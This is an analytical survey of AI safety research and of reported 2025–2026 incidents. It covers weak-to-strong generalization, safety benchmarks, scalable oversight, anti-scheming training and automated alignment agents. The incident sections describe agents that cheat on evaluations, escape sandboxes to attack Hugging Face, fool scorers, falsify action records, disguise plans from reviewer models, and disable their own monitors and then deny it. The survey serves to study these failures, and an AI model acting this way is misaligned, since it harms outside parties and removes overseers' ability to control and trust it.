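
In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) made the supervisor's task less familiar as well as harder, which they compare to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. A weak image classifier trained on clear photographs labelled photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor, so the measure was negative.

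This is closer to the real problem, since people overseeing a superintelligence would constantly face situations they had never seen. Jeon and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to use several weak supervisors and have the student learn during training how much weight to give each one. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which that was, and across their unfamiliar tasks the method beat the alternatives by more than 30 per cent. But it can only choose among the supervisors it has, so it can't help if every human overseer misunderstands a new situation in the same way.

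In April 2026, researchers connected with Anthropic had AI agents work on the problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). Two people first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a set of chatbot preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. The weak and strong models were both small, with roughly half a billion and four billion parameters.

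Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, where the gain of half a percentage point was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so nobody seems to have tried the 0.97 method on a commercial model.

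The failure on Claude Sonnet 4 is better evidence about transfer than the 0.97 result, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which makes it easy to find a method that suits one test. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, bypassing the teacher. Wen and colleagues blame the failed transfer partly on the crude way they asked the larger model for its opinion. They also tested only one idea at that scale, so a better attempt might succeed.

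### Which safety problems shrink as models improve

Some safety problems might disappear by themselves as models become more capable, and work on those would add little to long-term control. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to identify these problems in *Safetywashing*, whose title is their word for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

The researchers first gave each model a single capability score. They took each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of the 12 on which the models differed most. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in results, so a model that was good at one test was usually good at the others.

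They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety test, always counting a higher score as safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 that they are reversed, and 0 that they are unrelated. For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68.

| What the test measures | Name | Correlation with capability |
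|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people like | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) | Three attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
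| Avoiding harmful acts in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its score on TruthfulQA by building a bigger model and then announce progress on safety. The choice of formula can also make a safety measure track capability. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model is as confident as it should be, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it rewards correct answers as well as realistic confidence. The calibration error in the table doesn't reward correct answers, and most of the correlation disappears.

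Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave the problems that scale will solve and work on those that persist or get worse. This advice is useful for transfer because stronger models are also likely to have the faults in the last few rows of the table. But the solutions may not last, since a filter that stops this year's jailbreaks may be useless against next year's.

"Safetywashing" is less convincing when it dismisses scalable oversight as capability research under another name. It measures how well models answer the questions in GPQA and QuALITY, two datasets that oversight researchers use. Researchers chose such questions because they are hard for the overseer, so stronger models unsurprisingly answer more of them correctly. A test of an oversight method would have to measure whether a weaker judge can tell when the stronger model is wrong.

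The correlations also come from comparing models that different companies had trained for safety in different ways, so they can't show what would happen to one model as it grew. Newer studies suggest that some of the patterns depend on which models are in the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests for AI agents. The correlation between capability and its misalignment score was −0.45 with 21 models and −0.16 with 40, though the uncertainty was large enough that the true value might not have changed. Among models from the same organisation, the correlations varied in sign and averaged close to zero. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety.

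Safety may also not be a single quantity. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing* and found that the tests that didn't correlate with capability mostly didn't correlate with each other either, except for the three on jailbreaks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks. Those meant to measure the same ability usually ranked models in a similar order, but those meant to measure refusal or bias often didn't, and the correlation between their rankings was frequently near zero or negative. This doesn't necessarily mean that the tests are bad, since bias can take many forms. But showing that a method improves one safety score on a stronger model reveals little about its effect on the others.

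### Whether oversight keeps up with capability

*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists some methods that researchers have proposed for a weaker overseer to check a stronger system, including debate, in which two models argue before a judge, and self-critique, in which a model looks for faults in its own answers. It is hard to predict how well such methods will work as the gap between overseer and system grows.

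*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game in which one player tries to catch the other. Each player has a chess-style rating that depends on the model's general capability. Below a certain level of capability, a model is too weak to play at all. Above a higher level, more capability doesn't raise its rating, and between the two the rating rises linearly. Engels checked the idea on a version of Nim, then fitted it to four other games: Mafia, a party game of hidden identities; Debate; Backdoor Code, which involves flaws hidden in programs; and Wargames.

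Engels also studied nested oversight, in which people trust one model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then trust that model to oversee the next. I. J. Good expected machines to design better machines, and under nested oversight they would also have to oversee them. Under the chess formula, an overseer rated d points below its opponent wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)), so at 400 points below it wins about 9 per cent of the time. The table shows why the number of steps matters by dividing a 400-point gap into equal steps, assuming that the steps are independent and must all succeed. In the second game, the overseer has a 400-point head start. These numbers are invented and do not come from Engels.

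| Steps | Even game, each step | Even game, all steps | Game that favours the overseer, each step | Game that favours the overseer, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 36% | 2% | 85% | 52% |

In the even game, extra steps only add chances to fail. When the rules favour the overseer, two steps work better than either one or four. Engels likewise finds that nested oversight works only under certain conditions and has a best number of steps.

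Applying these results to superintelligence assumes that the straight-line trends continue beyond the models tested. They might not, because a system could discover a way of cheating that no weaker model had tried. The steps may not be independent either. If the first trusted model overlooks a kind of flaw and helps train the second, the second may overlook it too. An optimist can answer that people choose the rules of the game and can keep changing them to favour the overseer.

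### Training a model not to scheme

The experiments so far mostly involve models that make mistakes. A harder case is scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing because it has goals its developers would not accept. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Their stand-in for scheming was covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on a test on purpose. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against deception before acting, then tried it on 26 kinds of test that differed from the training.

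After the training, o3 took covert actions in 0.4 per cent of cases, down from 13 per cent. The training therefore carried over to new situations, but the researchers did not test whether it would carry over to a stronger model.

But o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of this, and more when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model having learned to behave well when it suspects a test. A more capable model would presumably recognise tests more often, so the same training could produce better test results that are weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

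The researchers could see the problem only because o3 reasons in words that people can mostly read, and a future system might not. More hopefully, the training largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had deliberately given them, which suggests that it changed more than their behaviour during tests. Further probing still turned up some misbehaviour.

### Narrow training with broad effects

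Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not tell the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave people. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class, so the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was supposed to be.

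*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) also found that training on narrow, misaligned data makes models misbehave in several other ways. To learn whether this misbehavior is predictable, the researchers trained a forecaster on the 12 weaker of their 17 models, then tested it on the five strongest, including GPT-4.1, using training data it had also not seen. A developer about to train a new model likewise has only the record of weaker ones to go on. A good forecaster would have to beat the simplest forecast, which is that a stronger model will misbehave wherever most of the weaker ones did.

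These findings suggest that near-term safety work could fix one fault in a model and cause another elsewhere. But if bad behaviour can spread from a narrow lesson, good behaviour might spread too, so fixing a few measurable faults could improve a model in ways that nobody had measured. Both effects could differ in a much stronger system, which might be better at keeping what it learned about code separate from everything else.

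### AI agents as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, reports the most direct test of whether fixes carry over to bigger models. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, checked its scores and tried again, for up to two days.

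Each fault had three to five tests, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements. An agent that made large improvements on two tests but none on a third would therefore score zero. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical skill or ability to follow instructions. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains remained. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not generalise. So for these faults, a repair can carry over to a larger model if researchers define the fault in several ways.

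Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after about six hours of work on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the researchers got one attempt and the agents' figure is the best of about 150. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a laboratory could afford the extra attempts.

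In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The two models score 156 and 158 on Epoch's index of general capability. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best version scored 65 per cent on a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet's version needed only about 2,400 training examples.

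The result is impressive for the cost, but the 65 per cent was measured on the same kind of conversations Sonnet had been working towards, so it probably overstates Sonnet's success. The gap between teacher and student was also tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues say they didn't check whether the improvements would survive heavy training on other tasks, which commercial models usually go through.

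A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, or 2.4 per cent. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. A few disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer, another copy of Claude, would approve it. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, the 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

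All of this depends on being able to measure the fault. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents would have no test to work on if a failure were new or rare. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues against relying on such agents for the rest of alignment research. Much of that research consists of vague questions, such as whether the evidence shows that a model is safe enough to use, and nobody can score the answers automatically. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could make systematic mistakes there that neither they nor people notice. The developers would then build the next, stronger model believing they had aligned it.

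Someone more hopeful about automation could point out that human researchers also make unnoticed mistakes, and that agents give people more time for the vague questions. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the models improve in the meantime. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may advance more slowly than capability, because some serious faults will appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each experiment on them will take at least as long.

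## What deployed systems have shown since 2016

In 2026 AI companies disclosed a series of failures that, unlike those studied in experiments, nobody had set out to look for. Some had gone unnoticed for months. Most involved AI agents that the companies were training, testing or using in their own work, so the failures are weaker evidence about the products that customers buy. But the agents acted on real networks and sometimes harmed outsiders, which makes the incidents a useful check on the arguments of the past decade.

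### Cheating that spoiled a measurement

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't do so reliably, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

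The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust, though other evidence suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This uncertainty is a practical problem for any company that plans to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, because the company has to measure that level.

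METR found the cheating partly reassuring because it was so easy to see. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, which suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour too. METR added that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This position is reasonable, even if a sceptic could complain that it makes good and bad behaviour both alarming, because METR thinks tests before release can't settle the question and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems. METR did not have such access here. OpenAI had to approve the post, and METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

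### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data called a flag. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability.

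OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May. An agent in training could not find a file, so it left a note asking for it on a shared service that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, which turned the service into a message board. Some agents also found flaws that let them reach the internet. The service crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI's security team rebuilt it. The leaders of the response did not realise how significant the messages were, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

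OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

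Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they already had.

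No person ordered the attack. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this message as authorisation. Some agents read the board and refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

### What companies disclosed afterwards

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, the earliest in April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters.

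More cases came out at OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI had known for weeks about agents that reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a coding forum. OpenAI then adopted a framework for disclosing such incidents and published six under it, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reported that later in September, OpenAI revealed that agents had accessed data on American government websites.

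Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI added four incidents to its list in October and called two of them critical. All four dated from June. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that one model made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to complete its task. Another model was supposed to look for public information but got into an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. The list then contained 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. OpenAI had typically found or published them months after they happened.

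In September, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

### The 2016 list against events

Each of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* now has at least one documented case in an advanced system, though some cases match the paper's descriptions better than others.

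| Problem | Clearest case of 2025 or 2026 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Agents used OpenAI's shared package service so heavily that it crashed | Well, because the crash was a by-product of their work |
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in METR's tests, and the Hugging Face agents tried to fool a scorer | Very well |
| Scalable oversight | An AI grader marked some answers correct without consistently flagging that the agent had taken hospital data without permission | Well, because the grader stood in for people who could not check every run |
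| Safe exploration | An agent in training used a stranger's exposed login token to search Hugging Face for a missing file | Partly, because the agent reasoned its way to the action and OpenAI reports no damage from it |
| Distributional shift | Agents trained to cooperate through an approved tool found an unapproved message board and followed instructions posted there | Partly, because some agents had already improvised such channels in training |

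A full table is less impressive than it looks because most of the cases come from one company, several belong to the same chain of events, and the categories are broad enough to cover many kinds of failure. There are also ordinary examples, which are easier to interpret. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a 2024 agent that left a user's computer unusable by making changes to it.

Even the investigators had trouble with scalable oversight. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Financiarul describes a case from October in which a model assigned to check results tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. If this happened often, the nested oversight that Engels studied would be hard to rely on.

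The 2016 list also omitted three of the four patterns to which OpenAI attributes the attack: persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from each other. It included the fourth, reward hacking, but its example of a cleaning robot involved no other agents. The list's five problems did not include concealment either, although Nate Soares of MIRI had expected it. The Hugging Face agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers, rather than just the automated graders.

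OpenAI illustrates reward hacking with a boat-racing game it studied in 2016, in which an agent kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. Its use of this example supports the view that knowledge about how weak systems fail also applies to strong ones. The evidence on solutions is less encouraging. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that new ones have become more complex as models have improved.

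### Which ordinary measures worked

Isolation failed at OpenAI largely because the models were so capable. The company had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws to escape, and they found another way out within days of the repairs in early July. Ordinary design choices also helped them. Many agents shared one login for the package service, which was not built to keep users apart, so they could leave each other notes without exploiting any flaw. Carelessness probably played a larger part at Anthropic, where the evaluations were misconfigured.

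The human response at OpenAI failed for familiar reasons. A team noticed the messages and the disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alarm went off, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents who were using the package service as a message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. A more obedient model would have made these mistakes less damaging, but OpenAI could have avoided them with the models it had.

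The safeguards in OpenAI's products might have prevented much of the attack. In tests, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would have taken part. That would not have guaranteed safety, because one agent's message was enough to start the board. OpenAI also devised these tests after the attack, when it knew which behaviour to look for.

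Shutting the models down worked once people decided to do it. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs after an alarm on 19 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the internal model's family. On 29 July it found and shut down another version that it had missed. By OpenAI's account, the difficulty was finding everything that was running rather than overcoming resistance. This is encouraging evidence that people can shut models down, but these agents were focused on a scorer and gave little sign of thinking about their own survival.

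OpenAI then paused some training of the models it meant to release, strengthened its sandboxes and assigned more staff to safety. The repairs it made during the pause did not end the problem. On 20 September an agent in a training run again got past the limits on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported, and OpenAI stopped the run and announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better sign. OpenAI tested for the kind of fault that had already caused harm, found it, and gave up a release that would have earned money. But a company can still use an unreleased model internally, and most of the known incidents happened inside companies.

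### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can check it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI relied on these records to reconstruct the attack, because agents had written things such as "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on. METR praised OpenAI for not training models to avoid writing such thoughts, since such training would pressure them to conceal their intentions.

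The method failed in July because OpenAI was not using it in these evaluations, although it already monitored reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test favours the monitors, because OpenAI improved them for the investigation using what it had learned from the attack, but the result suggests that a near-term method could have limited the harm.

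Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be losing its value, however. OpenAI has reported that it became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra, and around the time of that model's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the ability to monitor models was eroding fast. Monitoring works only if the model writes down what drives its actions in a form the monitor understands, and a stronger model won't necessarily do that. The decline happened without a paradigm change, so it fits MIRI's worry that methods will fail on stronger systems of the same kind better than it fits Jon Gauthier's worry that the systems will be replaced.

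OpenAI is nevertheless relying more on reasoning monitors. It now requires them whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation, and whenever Astra-class models use tools at all. This is sensible as long as an imperfect monitor is better than none. But the favourable estimate was for the models in the July attack, so it doesn't show how well the monitors would work on Astra.

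A monitor also has to keep running. On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent that had been told not to send workplace chat messages switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team. Three days later, OpenAI found that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied doing so, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and taken routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

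OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The agents may have followed instructions too eagerly, or the models may tend to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions could fix the first problem but would help much less with the second, and a model that had learned to evade monitoring might just do it less openly. The false denial is a reason to take that possibility seriously, although one case can't establish it.

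### Faulty tools or small losses of control

Sceptics can explain these incidents without invoking superintelligence. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had assigned tasks to persistent software that probably could not solve them, removed the usual safeguards and ignored alarms. Cal Newport and Oren Etzioni therefore blame the company rather than a rogue machine. On this view, the remedy is better engineering, as it was for industrial accidents before AI.

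Yoshua Bengio draws the opposite lesson in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), calling the incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. He told AFP that people like him had been expecting this for a long time, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. Carreira's remark does not count against Bengio's view, because Norbert Wiener's bottle factory also did its damage without malice.

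The attack is also relevant to the claim that machines will have no drives unless designers add them. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, login details and information that might be useful to the group. Nobody had deliberately built in this behavior, and it is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but it matches only part of the prediction. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is more like Steven Pinker's bee than a machine that puts its own survival first.

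Yann LeCun had trusted talented engineers to put in the obvious safeguards. OpenAI's engineers had studied reward hacking for ten years, but they still rewarded it by accident. The company's review found that cheating had earned rewards during training and became more common as training went on. Bengio describes the same mechanism in an essay that Financiarul quotes, saying that cheating becomes more likely when the scoring program misses it.

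The sceptics are probably right that a better-run company could have prevented the July attack, or at least kept it small. Bengio is right that the behaviour came from the way the models learned, and that nobody asked for it. These claims are compatible, so the incident alone doesn't settle the dispute. A better test is whether ordinary measures keep working as models improve, and the evidence since August is mixed. Known incidents since then have done much less damage than the July attack, which favours the sceptics, but the weakening of reasoning monitors counts against them.

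The increase in incidents OpenAI published in the autumn doesn't show that its agents were getting worse. OpenAI published more largely because it had started looking for incidents and had adopted a policy of disclosing them, and most of the 19 occurred in May or June.

### Limits of the record

None of this shows whether superintelligence is possible or when it might arrive. The agents were very good at finding flaws in software, but they misjudged the scorer and interfered with each other's work. A superintelligence would make fewer such mistakes. It might understand that it should not attack another company, or it might attack one without anyone finding out, and we can't learn which from weaker systems.

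The record also lacks reliable rates of misbehaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception, but it can't show how many times agents behaved well. We know a little more about the July attack, in which only about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part. But those agents were working without product safeguards, often on impossible tasks, so their rate of misbehaviour would be a poor estimate for a chatbot or a much stronger system.

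A larger gap is that the record contains only the incidents somebody noticed. OpenAI took months to find some of the cases from June, even though the agents had often written down their doubts in plain English. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR therefore asks investigators to consider whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. To find out, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The inquiry at OpenAI was narrower: it covered mostly one week in July and excluded the earlier training incidents.
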